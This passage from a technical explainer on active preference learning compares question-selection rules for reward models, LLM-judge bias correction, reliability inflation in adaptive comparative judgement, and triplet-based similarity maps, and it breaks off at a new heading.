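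Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, is one of the simplest ways to choose the next comparison. The program draws a set of utilities at random from its current distribution and selects the output that is best under that draw. It then redraws until a different output is best, and asks the person to compare the two. Suppose output A has a 60% chance of being the best, B has 35% and C has 5%. The program will compare A with B about 85% of the time and include C in the other 15% or so. It still tests C occasionally in case the early answers were misleading, but too rarely to estimate exactly how bad it is.

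A reward model has to score mediocre outputs as well as excellent ones, because a language model in training produces both. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, note that a model can correctly identify the best of three responses and still put the other two in the wrong order. They therefore aim to predict the preferred output in every pair, rather than only identify the best output.

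For this target, they argue that D-optimal design wastes questions. It considers how wide our margin of error is for each utility gap, but not whether the margin includes zero. Suppose we estimate one gap at 1.5 ± 1 and another at 0.1 ± 0.3. The first is more uncertain, but we already know which output wins. Zhao and Jun's simpler rule picks the pair with the largest value of

margin of error − |estimated gap|

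which is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second. In one constructed case with d separate weights, all equal to 1 except for one small weight ε, they prove that a rule based only on the margin needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while theirs needs d + 1/ε². With ten weights and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 1,000 against 110, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The drawback is that this rule keeps giving raters near-ties, which are the pairs they find hardest, and a reward model that gets a near-tie wrong makes only a small error in utility. The extra precision is worthwhile if a developer needs the right order for every pair, but harder to justify if the reward model only has to steer training in roughly the right direction. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained on it.

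### What the rules cost to compute

In the table, N is the number of outputs, P the number of candidate pairs, d the number of features and S the number of samples used to represent the distribution. The last column shows how the computation needed to choose one question scales, ignoring constant factors.

| Rule | Preferred pair | Work per question |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Predicted answer closest to 50:50 | P × d |
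| D-optimal design | Largest log(1 + p(1 − p) · xᵀΣx) | P × d² |
| Zhao and Jun's simple rule | Largest margin of error minus estimated gap | P × d² |
| Expected information gain | Largest H(average p) − average of H(p) | P × S × d |
| Thompson sampling | Best outputs under two random draws | N × d |

For 1,000 pairs, ten features and 1,000 samples, calculating information gain takes around 10 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. Updating the distribution often takes more computation. Bayes' rule has no exact solution for the Bradley–Terry model with continuous weights, so programs approximate the updated distribution with samples or a bell curve. Gaussian processes, flexible models that don't assume utility is a weighted sum, need computation proportional to the cube of the number of answers. Simpler models can avoid the problem. *Cold-Start Personalization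 via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), for instance, predicts a new user's preferences using linear regressions with about 12,000 parameters in total, and both the update and the information gain have exact formulas.

Retraining a reward model built on a large language model after every answer would be too slow. *BatchBALD* (2019) identifies this as a bottleneck for deep learning in general. The models used in robotics are smaller, but *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) notes that people still have to wait while the program works out its next question. Both papers therefore choose questions in batches.

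If we fill a batch with the pairs that have the highest individual scores, they may all give us nearly the same information. For example, if a batch contained Query 1 twice, the scores would add up to 1.06 bits, more than the 1 bit of uncertainty we started with. The two answers together would give us only 0.74 bits.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, found this kind of redundancy when they chose batches by information gain alone. They added a second term to the score that favours prompts unlike those already selected. To reduce computation, they left the language model unchanged and trained several small networks on its internal representation of each text. They used disagreement among these networks to approximate disagreement among hypotheses. This makes information gain practical to compute for large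 models, although a handful of networks is a crude substitute for a full distribution.

### Generating a pair instead of searching for one

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of outputs, so a pool of 500 outputs contains 124,750 pairs. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, avoid searching most of these pairs by calculating what the ideal pair would look like. They represent each output as a list of numbers that gives its position in an embedding space. The rater also has a position in this space and prefers outputs nearer to it.

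The Info-Synth method builds a pair in three steps. It first centers the two outputs on the current best guess of the rater's position, which makes both answers equally likely. It then places the outputs on a line through that point, in the direction where the rater's position is most uncertain. Finally, it searches for the best distance between them. The computation grows as S × d² instead of P × S × d. For 500 outputs in ten dimensions, this reduces the computation by a factor of roughly 12,000, though constant factors will change the actual reduction.

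This works well when every point in the space corresponds to something a person can judge. The researchers used it to tune the controller of a simulated robot, where every combination of settings produces some movement. A point in a space of texts may not correspond to anything a person can judge. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) proves that choosing the queries makes efficient learning possible where passively collected noisy comparisons often don't. It also acknowledges the common complaint that artificial queries are uninterpretable.

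For summaries of Reddit posts, Nadagouda and colleagues therefore looked for existing pairs that resembled the ideal one. They used a quick formula to compare whole pairs with the ideal pair, because replacing each ideal output with its nearest neighbour can produce two outputs that are too close together or differ in the wrong direction. They then calculated the full information gain for only the most promising 20% or 60% of pairs. This predicted preferences about as well as scoring every pair and took much less time.

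Another approach is to generate the instructions for making an output. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, construct prompts for an image generator and ask people to compare the images. The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, so the researchers optimise how often each word should appear at each position, which is a far smaller problem. Their method fixes how it will generate every question before the first answer arrives, which saves computation during the session but means it can't adapt to the rater's answers. Fixing this in advance also requires assuming that all the options in a question are equally likely to win.

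### Pairs that people can't judge reliably

All of these scores depend on a model of how people answer, and the usual model, Bradley–Terry, can be wrong about extreme pairs. It implies that a larger gap in utility always makes the choice more predictable. Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people also become unreliable when two options are so different that they have no shared basis for comparison. For example, someone might struggle to say whether a haiku or a 3,000-word essay is the better response to a vague prompt.

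They propose that the noise in each judgement grows with the option's distance from what the rater wants. If D_A and D_B are the squared distances of A and B from the rater's ideal, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ( (D_B − D_A) / (s · √(D_A² + D_B²)) )

where s sets the overall level of noise. To see the effect, put a rater at 0.5 on a scale from concise to thorough and show pairs of outputs at equal distances on either side of zero. With s = 0.5, the two models give these chances that the rater picks the output nearer to their ideal:

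| Positions of the two outputs | Usual model, σ(D_B − D_A) | Model with distance-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 and 0.01 | 50% | 53% |
| −1 and 1 | 88% | 85% |
| −10 and 10 | Almost 100% | 57% |

The usual model predicts a decisive answer for the most extreme pair, so a selection rule based on it tends to choose that pair. Under the new model, the rule tends to choose the middle pair. The new model is a plausible account of how people judge, but it needs more direct testing. On synthetic data, Info-Synth clearly outperformed an earlier synthesis method at the higher noise level, but that method was designed for a different model of how people answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the search procedure than for the new model's account of how people judge.

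A rater can also report the difficulty directly. Bıyık and colleagues extend their choice model to include an "About Equal" button, which makes near-ties usable as answers. However, pressing it doesn't show whether the person found the options equally good or impossible to compare.

### Telling the rater what to look at

A well-chosen pair may still fail if the rater pays attention to a feature other than the one being tested. Suppose a program is used to measure a rater's preference about hedging, and it shows two answers that differ in hedging and slightly in length. If the rater notices only the length, they will choose based on length, and the program will wrongly count the choice as evidence about hedging.

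In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robotics study from October 2026, Merker, Walker and Bobu address this by telling people which features the robot is unsure about. Their robot first learns from demonstrations, such as a person guiding its arm as it carries a cup of coffee. People can't attend to everything at once, so they may keep the cup away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from a person. The method sorts the features into those the person taught well, those they neglected and those irrelevant to the task.

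This sorting changes the starting distribution. The robot keeps its weight estimates for the well-taught features, treats the weights of the neglected features as unknown and holds those of the irrelevant features near zero. Choosing questions by information gain then favours the neglected features, where most of the uncertainty is. In simulations, the robot's behaviour after five questions scored 13% higher than with the standard starting distribution.

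The robot also introduces its questions with a sentence naming the neglected feature and asking the person to focus on it. When it interprets the answer, it uses

P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σ β_k · w_k · x_k )

where β_k is zero for every feature the person was not asked to consider. The answer therefore changes only the weights that the question was about.

Twelve people tried the system in simulation, answering ten comparisons per task with and without each improvement. The new starting distribution and the explanations each helped the robot recover the intended goal, and using both helped more. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but participants didn't significantly prefer having them, and one said they liked balancing the features themselves. A related problem appeared in simulations where only one feature had been neglected. Explanations helped at first, but performance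 then declined because the answers didn't show how to trade that feature off against the others.

The study also told participants which goal to teach. It shows that directing attention can help people communicate a known objective. When researchers want to find out what raters value, directing their attention could distort the result, since a rater told to focus on hedging may give it more weight than they normally would.

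### Language models that propose features and write questions

The methods so far assume that someone has already listed the relevant features. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) introduced OPEN, an early system that removed this requirement. OPEN uses a language model to generate ideas and wording, and a Bayesian model to keep track of the evidence.

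The task in their experiment was to predict which news articles a person would want to read. GPT-4 listed ten features, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by likely importance. The Bayesian model began with a wider range of possible weights for higher-ranked features, on the assumption that people differ most on the most important features. Each option in a question had exactly two of the ten features, so there were 45 possible options and 990 possible pairs of options. The program picked the pair with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 turned it into a readable question with two example articles.

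OPEN represented uncertainty about a person's preferences as a set of imaginary people, each with their own weights. After each answer, it gave more influence to the imaginary people who would probably have answered the same way, fitted a bell curve to the reweighted set and drew a new set from it. It made predictions by averaging the imaginary people's choices.

In each version of the experiment, about 40 people answered questions for five minutes and then chose between two real articles 15 times. OPEN's questions led to better predictions than comparisons that GPT-4 devised without the Bayesian model. Even with the same questions and answers, GPT-4 made worse predictions than the Bayesian model, so the explicit record of weights was useful in itself. Performance fell sharply when participants had to interpret lists of features without GPT-4's wording, and one participant described being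 "thoroughly confused".

When GPT-4 made the predictions, however, its own open-ended questions worked far better than either kind of pairwise question. OPEN couldn't use answers to open-ended questions because its Bayesian model could only process choices between two options. It also couldn't add a feature during the conversation, so if GPT-4's original list omitted something important to a reader, more questions wouldn't reveal it.

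Later systems have loosened both restrictions. *BED-LLM* (2025) describes a person's taste in films with a paragraph of text instead of a list of features, but still chooses questions by expected information gain. In tests with 200 simulated film fans, it produced better recommendations than either a language model that chose questions freely or a rule based on uncertainty alone. This is some evidence that the distinction between Query 1 and Query 2 also matters in open conversation. The advantage was clearest when the questioner and the film fan were different language models. That case is more realistic because a real person won't answer as the questioning model would.

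*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on OPEN. Its system can ask for a comparison, ask which of two features matters more, check for a firm rule or interpret a free-text statement, and every answer updates the same distribution. It can also add features during a conversation. It scores questions by how much they should reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the available options, so it avoids asking about weights that wouldn't change the recommendation. It stops when the ranking has been stable for several turns.

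The researchers tested GUIDE on five simulated investors choosing from 75 portfolios. After one question, its recommendations fell short of the best portfolio by an average of 0.28 units of utility, compared with 0.68 for OPEN. After five, its shortfall was 0.04, more than 90% below OPEN's. A version of GUIDE limited to pairwise comparisons began at the same level, so the wider choice of questions can't explain the early lead. Both versions used features and starting estimates derived from a survey of real investors, while OPEN used a language model's guesses.

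The extra question types helped over the first few turns but sometimes hurt later. For two of the five investors, the full system reached a good recommendation quickly and then wavered, while the version with only pairwise comparisons improved more steadily and finished ahead. The researchers suspect that a less recently used question type can score well on expected information gain and still disturb an estimate that was already good. They had also needed to adjust the scores so that certain types weren't chosen for predicted gains that rarely materialised. A language model played all five investors, each with fixed weights, so these tests don't show how the system would perform with people whose answers are less consistent.

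## Whether adaptive selection saves human effort

Adaptive selection saves human effort if raters spend less total time and produce an equally good result. The number of labels (recorded answers to comparisons) is only a rough guide to that time. If a program needs 30% fewer labels but picks pairs that take 50% longer to judge, raters spend 5% more time.

It also matters who supplies the labels, because people answering live may get tired, hesitate over near-ties or change their minds. To avoid the cost of live raters, researchers often use an AI model as the judge or replay stored human labels. Replaying lets them count labels but not measure how long people take. The 2026 experiments on language models described below all used one or both substitutes, so they provide only indirect evidence about human effort.

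### Pairs with a large gap in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a large saving, with a language model supplying all the labels. Thirty models answered each prompt. A group of small neural networks estimated the quality of every output and the uncertainty of that estimate, and a selection rule then picked two outputs to compare. The language model scored each of the two from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the output with the higher average counted as preferred.

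The researchers used the resulting pairs to train a reward model and, separately, a language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts the language model directly, without a reward model, to make preferred outputs more likely and rejected ones less likely.

Two new rules are designed to select pairs with a large gap in predicted quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling draws utilities at random from the current estimates twice, then pairs the best output in one draw with the worst in the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap. If the estimates are 2 ± 0.5 for output A and 0 ± 1 for output B, their largest plausible gap is 2.5 − (−1) = 3.5.

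The table shows how many percentage points each rule added to the starting model's average on four benchmarks (50.6%) and to its score on a test of reward models (29.0%). The researchers treat differences below 0.8 points on the benchmark average and 2 points on the reward model test as noise.

| Rule | Outputs to judge per prompt | Gain for the language model | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
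| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Double Thompson sampling (two likely winners) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain pair) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of all 30 outputs | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large Qwen model against small Qwen model | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

With the two new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 labeled pairs produced better language models than 60,000 random pairs. The researchers attribute this to a cleaner training signal. Ordinary Thompson sampling tends to compare two strong outputs, so the model learns to avoid an output that was almost as good as the winner. A large gap in quality between the two outputs makes it clearer what to imitate and what to avoid.

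The gap seems to matter more than the adaptive selection. The last rule in the table used no labels and assumed that a model with 32 billion parameters had given a better answer than one with 0.6 billion. It produced the best language model, but that lead came mostly from one benchmark, and the rule did poorly for reward models and with two other training algorithms. Still, a developer who only wants to run DPO on common tasks may not need human labels for this step.

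The saving was also smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset collected without active selection. Pairs with a large gap in quality are also a poor way to learn about a rater's taste. If a rater prefers a sound answer about leftover rice to a garbled one, we still don't know whether they like hedging.

### Near-ties and stored human labels

Zhao and Jun's rule picks pairs whose winner is still in doubt, which is almost the opposite choice. They tested it on Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers, in which people had already chosen the better output in each pair. A small language model converted the texts into numbers, and the program learned only the weights on those numbers, requesting 50 stored labels at a time.

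Averaged over 50 runs, their rule predicted held-out human choices better than random selection and four other rules. D-optimal design started well but then stalled, because the version they tested didn't use the answers. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but eventually predicted nearly as well as their rule.

They also checked whether the reward models could pick good outputs. For each of 1,000 new prompts, each reward model chose the best of eight outputs, and two larger reward models scored the choices. Zhao and Jun's rule did better than all five alternatives at all three labelling budgets, but some confidence intervals included zero. This is reasonable evidence that choosing near-ties can help when the goal is to train a reward model, though it doesn't show how long people would take to judge them.

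Stored human labels have also produced a negative result. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, a 2026 paper on simulated control tasks, relies mainly on artificial labels that always favour the movement with the higher true score. When the researchers used labels from many crowdworkers instead, none of the methods they tested did better with active selection than with random selection, and none predicted the labels well. They had designed their own method for a single rater, so disagreement among the crowdworkers may explain the failure.

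### Dividing the labels between people and a model

A program could also use fewer human labels by letting the model label the easy cases. In *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a model writes eight solutions to each maths or physics question. The program labels a solution with the most common final answer as preferred and one with the rarest answer as rejected. It usually keeps these labels when the solutions mostly agree, and sends the questions with the most disagreement to an outside judge.

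Because a model can make the same mistake in all eight solutions, the program also sends the judge some questions on which the solutions agree. It picks those least similar to questions where the judge has already confirmed the model's label. In the last round of training on grade-school maths, about 83% of the labels it flagged this way were wrong.

Xu and colleagues present CoAct as collaboration between humans and AI, but in their experiments GPT-5 replaced the human and was given the correct answers. It supplied 300 labels in each of four rounds. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 23.5% to 43.6% with CoAct, and to 34.6% when GPT-5 labelled random pairs.

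Most of that advantage came from the model's own labels and the extra practice questions it had written, rather than from choosing the judge's questions well. When the researchers removed both but kept the selection rule, accuracy was 36.4%, only 1.8 points above random selection. On competition maths, the same reduced version scored 12.0%, against 12.1% for random selection.

It's unclear how this would work for preferences. Counting final answers makes sense when a question has one correct answer, and Xu and colleagues tested only such questions. Eight answers about leftover rice might all say to throw it out but differ in length, warmth and hedging, which is what we want to ask the rater about.

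### When random pairs work just as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found little or no benefit from active selection in online DPO, where a model writes new outputs during training for a judge to compare. They trained four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, using prompts from Anthropic's dataset and UltraFeedback that covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Three reward models of varying quality and several versions of GPT-5 supplied the labels, so again no person judged the outputs live.

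One study tested an active strategy that first picked the prompts where the model was most uncertain what to write, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward. It measured success by how often a judge preferred the trained model's outputs to those of its starting version. For Qwen3-1.7B, active selection had no significant advantage over random selection when a strong reward model was the judge, and it did worse when GPT-5-mini was the judge. It also made each training cycle take about 20 times as long. The extra computer time might be worthwhile if it reduced the need for expensive human labels, but here it did not.

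Active selection did help in one case, when Gemma-2B was learning to avoid harmful answers. With random pairs, some runs collapsed, and average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, it changed by less than half a point. The difference between the two methods was much smaller for the Qwen and Llama models in the same test.

The benchmarks also showed that a judge's preferences can be a misleading measure of success. With the weakest judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons against their starting versions while losing over 10 points of benchmark accuracy.

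Oh and colleagues think random selection does so well because modern models already have most of the knowledge they need, so training mainly adjusts their style, and random pairs of their own outputs contain enough variety for that. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only one active strategy, two datasets and no model above 7 billion parameters. Larger models might benefit even less, but they might respond to training differently. The researchers also call for tests with a wider range of judges and measures.

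### Why the results differ

ActiveUltraFeedback and the strategy in *Random Is Hard to Beat* both favour large gaps, so the selection rule alone can't explain why one helped and the other didn't. The pool of outputs may be part of the reason. ActiveUltraFeedback drew on 30 models of very different abilities, so its pool contained large gaps. *Random Is Hard to Beat* compared outputs from a single model at a single stage of training, where the gaps were probably smaller. Neither paper tested this explanation directly.

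How much the selection method matters also depends on how well the model performs at the start. In the CoAct experiments, the best and worst methods finished 9.0 points apart on grade-school maths for Llama 3 8B, but only 1.3 points apart for Qwen3 4B, which began at 88%. On physics questions, where the same Qwen model began at 36%, random selection brought it to 44% and the best of the older selection rules brought it to 52%. But on competition maths, none of those older rules beat random selection, even though Qwen began at 69% and had room to improve.

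The choice of selection method also depends on the goal. InfoMax, which picks the most uncertain pair, produced a reward model about as good as the one from random selection, but one of the worst language models. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that a reward model benefits more from variety, since random selection also worked well for it. A third goal is to estimate a rater's feature weights, and even a pair of mediocre outputs can help with that if it separates the effect of length from the effect of hedging.

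The goal also determines how much harm noisy labels do. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater picks the worse of two outputs about 48% of the time if their utilities differ by 0.1, but only 5% of the time if they differ by 3. A language model trained directly on one label per near-tie is therefore trained on labels that are wrong almost half the time. If the same labels are used to estimate a few weights, many of the errors average out, because every label bears on the same weights. This helps explain why Zhao and Jun succeeded with near-ties and Melikidze and colleagues succeeded with large gaps.

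Tests with model judges may overstate how well a rule that selects near-ties would work with human raters. A model judge can be set to give the same answer every time, even for a near-tie, whereas people often contradict themselves.

### Model judges with biases

A model judge can also be consistently wrong, and active selection can make this worse. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge's errors may cancel out in a typical set of comparisons but not in an actively selected one.

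Suppose a judge favours direct answers 10 percentage points too often for factual questions and 10 points too rarely for emotional ones. If the pairs are split evenly between the two kinds of question, the average error is zero. If the program takes 80% of its pairs from factual questions because it rates them as more informative, the average error becomes 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points in favour of directness. A developer who had checked the judge on the original mix would not expect this bias.

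Du and colleagues therefore estimate human preferences and the judge's bias together:

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(w·x + a·v)

Here x is the list of feature differences between the outputs and w the weights people give them, while v describes the differences that trigger the judge's bias and a measures its strength. If there is only one weight of each kind, the information that the judge's labels provide about w is

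I_w − I_wa² / I_a

I_w is the information the labels would provide about the weights if we already knew the bias, I_a is the corresponding information about the bias, and I_wa measures how much the two overlap. If x and v are identical in every selected pair, the result is zero, because we can't tell whether the judge's labels reflect what people like or its own bias. The selection method favours pairs that help distinguish the two. It also prioritises the weights that most affect the final system's behaviour.

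The researchers tested this on 49,635 stored comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using human votes and the recorded verdicts of 17 model judges. Each run added between 32 and 512 human labels and between 256 and 1,024 judge labels. They measured regret, a penalty for how far the resulting system would depart from one based on a separate set of human votes. Their method had 29.1% less regret than the same design without the adjustment for bias, and 59% less than random selection. Picking the pairs with the most uncertain answers was worse than both random selection and adding no new labels.

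However, the new method hardly improved predictions of individual human votes. Its accuracy was 58.27%, compared with 58.22% for random selection. The method also learned about the judges' biases from 8,575 comparisons that people had already labelled, which the researchers did not count in the budget. In a simulation, the adjustment did more harm than good when there was little earlier data, and became worthwhile only with about twice as much earlier data as new data. The method could save human work for a developer who already has thousands of human votes, but a new project would have to collect them first.

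### How selection can distort its own evaluation

A reward model's score on pairs selected by a program depends on the selection rule. Even a perfect reward model scores poorly on near-ties, because raters' answers are close to coin flips, while a mediocre one scores well on pairs with large gaps. Researchers can avoid this by setting aside a random sample of pairs for testing. A program's estimate of its own precision is harder to correct, as a dispute about school assessment shows.

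In adaptive comparative judgement, teachers or examiners look at two pieces of student work and say which is better, and a program pairs pieces with similar current scores. The judges are people answering live. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays, and reported a reliability of 0.97. The usual measure is

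reliability = (V − E) / V

where V is the variance of the essays' estimated scores and E is the average squared error that the model expects in those scores. A value of 0.97 implies that only 3% of the variation is error.

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate the reliability estimate. They obtained values above 0.8 even from random data, for which the true reliability is zero. A value above 0.8 means that the estimated scores have at least five times as much variance as the model attributes to error.

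If 100 essays are equally good, half will still win their first comparison by luck. The program then pairs winners with winners and losers with losers. An essay that wins again has beaten another winner, so its score rises further. Comparing the luckiest essays with the unluckiest would show that they are equally good, but the program rarely requests those comparisons because the scores already predict a clear winner.

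Bramley and Vitello then tested for this inflation with real examiners. According to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, separate groups judged the same 150 English essays using either adaptive or random pairs. Adaptive pairs gave a reliability of 0.97, which the researchers reduced to 0.84 after estimating the inflation from a subset of essays where examiners compared every possible pair. Random pairs gave 0.72. Adaptive selection may therefore have improved reliability, but by much less than the original figure suggested. Scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with outside measures, so the adaptive scores were not clearly more valid.

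Pollitt replied to the criticism with simulations. Bramley and Vitello called his argument circular because he had based the true spread of quality on earlier adaptive studies, whose spread was in dispute. A later reanalysis, *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024), attributes much of the problem to how Bramley and Vitello calculated the scores. Its results strongly suggest that they had not penalised extreme scores enough, which caused the most bias in the adaptive study. If so, better estimation could reduce the inflation without giving up adaptive pairing. RM Compare, which sells the method, says in *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that Bramley's critique strengthened the method and tells users that the results are now reliable, but the company has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

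*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) raises the more basic problem that the true variance the reliability formula is meant to capture is known only in simulations. The paper recommends measures based on how uncertain each item's rank is. A more direct check is to have two groups of judges rank the items separately and see whether their rankings agree, since chance results in one group are unlikely to recur in the other, but this requires more judgements.

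Zhao and Jun faced a similar problem because their margins of error are guaranteed only if earlier answers did not influence the choice of questions. The more elaborate of their two algorithms therefore repeats all the questions from its main stage and bases the final estimate on the new answers. This restores the guarantee but doubles the number of labels for that stage, which could cancel much of the savings from adaptive selection.

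## Recovering which outputs people see as alike

A vote shows which output a rater prefers, but not which differences they noticed. If someone's choices between two answers about leftover rice look random, the answers may seem the same to them, or very different but equally good. Asking raters how similar the answers are can distinguish these cases. It can also reveal agreement between people with opposite tastes. Someone who likes blunt answers and someone who hates them may both say that "No. Throw it out." is more like "Don't eat it." than like 120 words of caveats.

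People are usually asked for a triplet judgement: is item A more like B or more like C? Nobody has to use a numerical scale or list the relevant features beforehand. Canal, Fenu and Rozell (2019), in *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning*, point out that the reference item, A, makes this possible. Without one, people would need some other criterion for ranking the items.

### From triplets to a map

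Ordinal embedding uses triplet judgements to place items on a d-dimensional map so that similar items are close together. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg, 2019) explains the method for perception researchers.

If someone says that A is more like B than like C, the answer becomes the constraint |A − B| < |A − C|, where |A − B| is the distance between A and B. A program could look for the map that satisfies the most constraints, but people make mistakes, so some constraints conflict. Moving an item slightly in the right direction also often leaves the number of satisfied constraints unchanged, which gives the program little guidance.

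Stochastic triplet embedding, a method from 2012, solves both problems by turning distances into probabilities:

P(A is more like B than C) = σ(|A − C|² − |A − B|²)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with an item's utility replaced by minus its squared distance from A. If B is 1 unit from A and C is 1.5 units away, people choose B about 78% of the time. If C is 3 units away, they almost always choose B. The program then looks for the positions that minimise

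L = −Σ log P(recorded answer)

where the sum runs over all the answers. It starts with random positions and moves the items in small steps. If someone said that A is more like B, but the current map makes that answer unlikely, the program moves A and B closer together and A and C further apart. Unlike the Bradley–Terry likelihood, L can have several separate low points, so the starting positions matter. Haghiri and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times and kept the map that violated the fewest answers.

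An older method, the crowd kernel, uses a different formula, which Lohaus, Hennig and von Luxburg (2019) give in *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings*:

P(A is more like B than C) = (|A − C|² + μ) / (|A − B|² + |A − C|² + 2μ)

If the constant μ is close to zero, only the ratio of the distances matters. People then choose B about 69% of the time, whether the distances are 1 and 1.5 or 10 and 15. Under stochastic triplet embedding, they would be nearly certain to choose B in the second case.

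The map's position and orientation are arbitrary because we can slide, rotate or reflect it without changing any distance. The axes therefore have no meaning of their own. If short outputs are on the left and long ones on the right, a rotated map with short outputs at the top fits just as well. Enlarging the map doesn't change which constraints hold, so its scale is also arbitrary unless the choice model links distance to noise, as stochastic triplet embedding does.

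The analyst also has to choose the number of dimensions. Extra dimensions can always fit the recorded answers at least as well, so a fairer test is whether the map predicts answers that weren't used to fit it. Haghiri and colleagues asked each of three people 6,000 random triplet questions about 100 distorted versions of a landscape picture. A second dimension clearly improved the predictions, but further dimensions mostly made little difference, even though the researchers had varied three settings to make the distortions. The best maps got about 15% of the held-out answers wrong, partly because the participants contradicted themselves on about a tenth of the questions they answered three times.

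### How many questions a map needs

Any three items allow three triplet questions, one with each item as the reference, so 100 items allow 3 × 161,700 = 485,100 questions. Most of the answers follow from the others. In theory, placing n items in d dimensions takes on the order of n·d·log n answers, or about 2,300 for 100 items in five dimensions (100 × 5 × 4.6). Roughly, this is because the map has n·d coordinates, distinguishing n positions along an axis takes about log₂ n bits, and each answer provides at most one bit.

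This formula leaves out a constant factor, which can be large. Haghiri and colleagues use logarithms to base 2, which gives about 3,300 answers in our example, and suggest starting with that many or twice as many. In an error-free simulation by Lohaus and colleagues, with 50 items in two dimensions, the uncertainty estimates indicated that there was enough data at roughly ten times n·d·log n. The same factor would mean 23,000 answers in our example.

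People can judge pictures quickly. Haghiri and colleagues allowed 4.5 seconds per question, and participants almost never ran out of time. Three text outputs of 120 words each would take about a minute and a half to read at 240 words a minute, so 2,300 questions could take nearly 60 hours. Raters would soon recognise the outputs and speed up, but mapping long texts would still take a lot of rater time.

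Showing many items on one screen can considerably reduce the cost of collecting triplets. In *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons* (2014), people chose the four pictures most similar to a reference picture from a grid of 16. Each chosen picture is closer to the reference than each of the 12 others, so one screen provides up to 48 triplets. The researchers collected 19,199 triplets about food from 408 screens for $5.10. A map based on only 408 random triplets put a steak among the desserts. This approach would be difficult to use for chatbot outputs because few people could keep 16 of them in mind at once.

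### Choosing which items to compare

Adaptive selection looks promising because so many answers are predictable. The crowd kernel method takes each item in turn as the reference and looks for the two other items whose comparison is expected to reveal the most about the reference's position.

Canal and colleagues extended this with InfoTuple. Raters rank several items by their similarity to a reference, and the rule measures expected information gain about the whole map, including the positions of the items being ranked. To estimate this, the program repeatedly adds random errors to the distances on its current map and calculates the probability of each ranking. It then scores each question with the same formula as BALD. A ranking of four items contains six triplet answers, but the researchers fitted the map using only the three that compare neighbours in the ranking.

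In simulations with 500 items, InfoTuple recovered the true map better than random questions or the crowd kernel's rule, even after the researchers allowed for the extra triplets in longer rankings. They then tested it with more than 7,000 people, who answered 192,000 questions about 3,000 food pictures. For the same total answering time, InfoTuple led to better predictions of unseen triplets than random questions. Ranking four pictures also worked better than choosing between two, and people could rank up to six with only a modest increase in time. Answers to longer questions were also more coherent, perhaps because the extra pictures made it clearer which kind of similarity was relevant. The researchers discarded batches that contained inconsistent answers to a repeated question, so the method might do worse with unfiltered answers.

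Lohaus and colleagues found much less benefit from adaptive selection. They simulated noisy triplet answers about 200 points from a satellite dataset and placed the points in five dimensions. They started with 2,000 random triplets and added batches of 1,000 until they had 10,000, choosing either random triplets or the ones with the most uncertain answers. Adaptive selection noticeably improved predictions of triplet answers, but the resulting maps were no better for classifying the points or clustering them.

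Their rule is a form of uncertainty sampling, so it may have wasted questions on cases where B and C are equally far from A. But that can't fully explain the result, because an approximate information-gain rule wasn't competitive in their tests either. Haghiri and colleagues, from the same research group, report that random triplets outperformed every other strategy the group had tried over many years, including rules based on confidence and difficulty.

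The positive and negative results don't directly conflict, because they come from different data and selection rules. For simple triplets, random selection is a sensible default and also provides a fair sample for testing the map. InfoTuple is more attractive when people can easily take in several items at once.

### Dimensions that people can name

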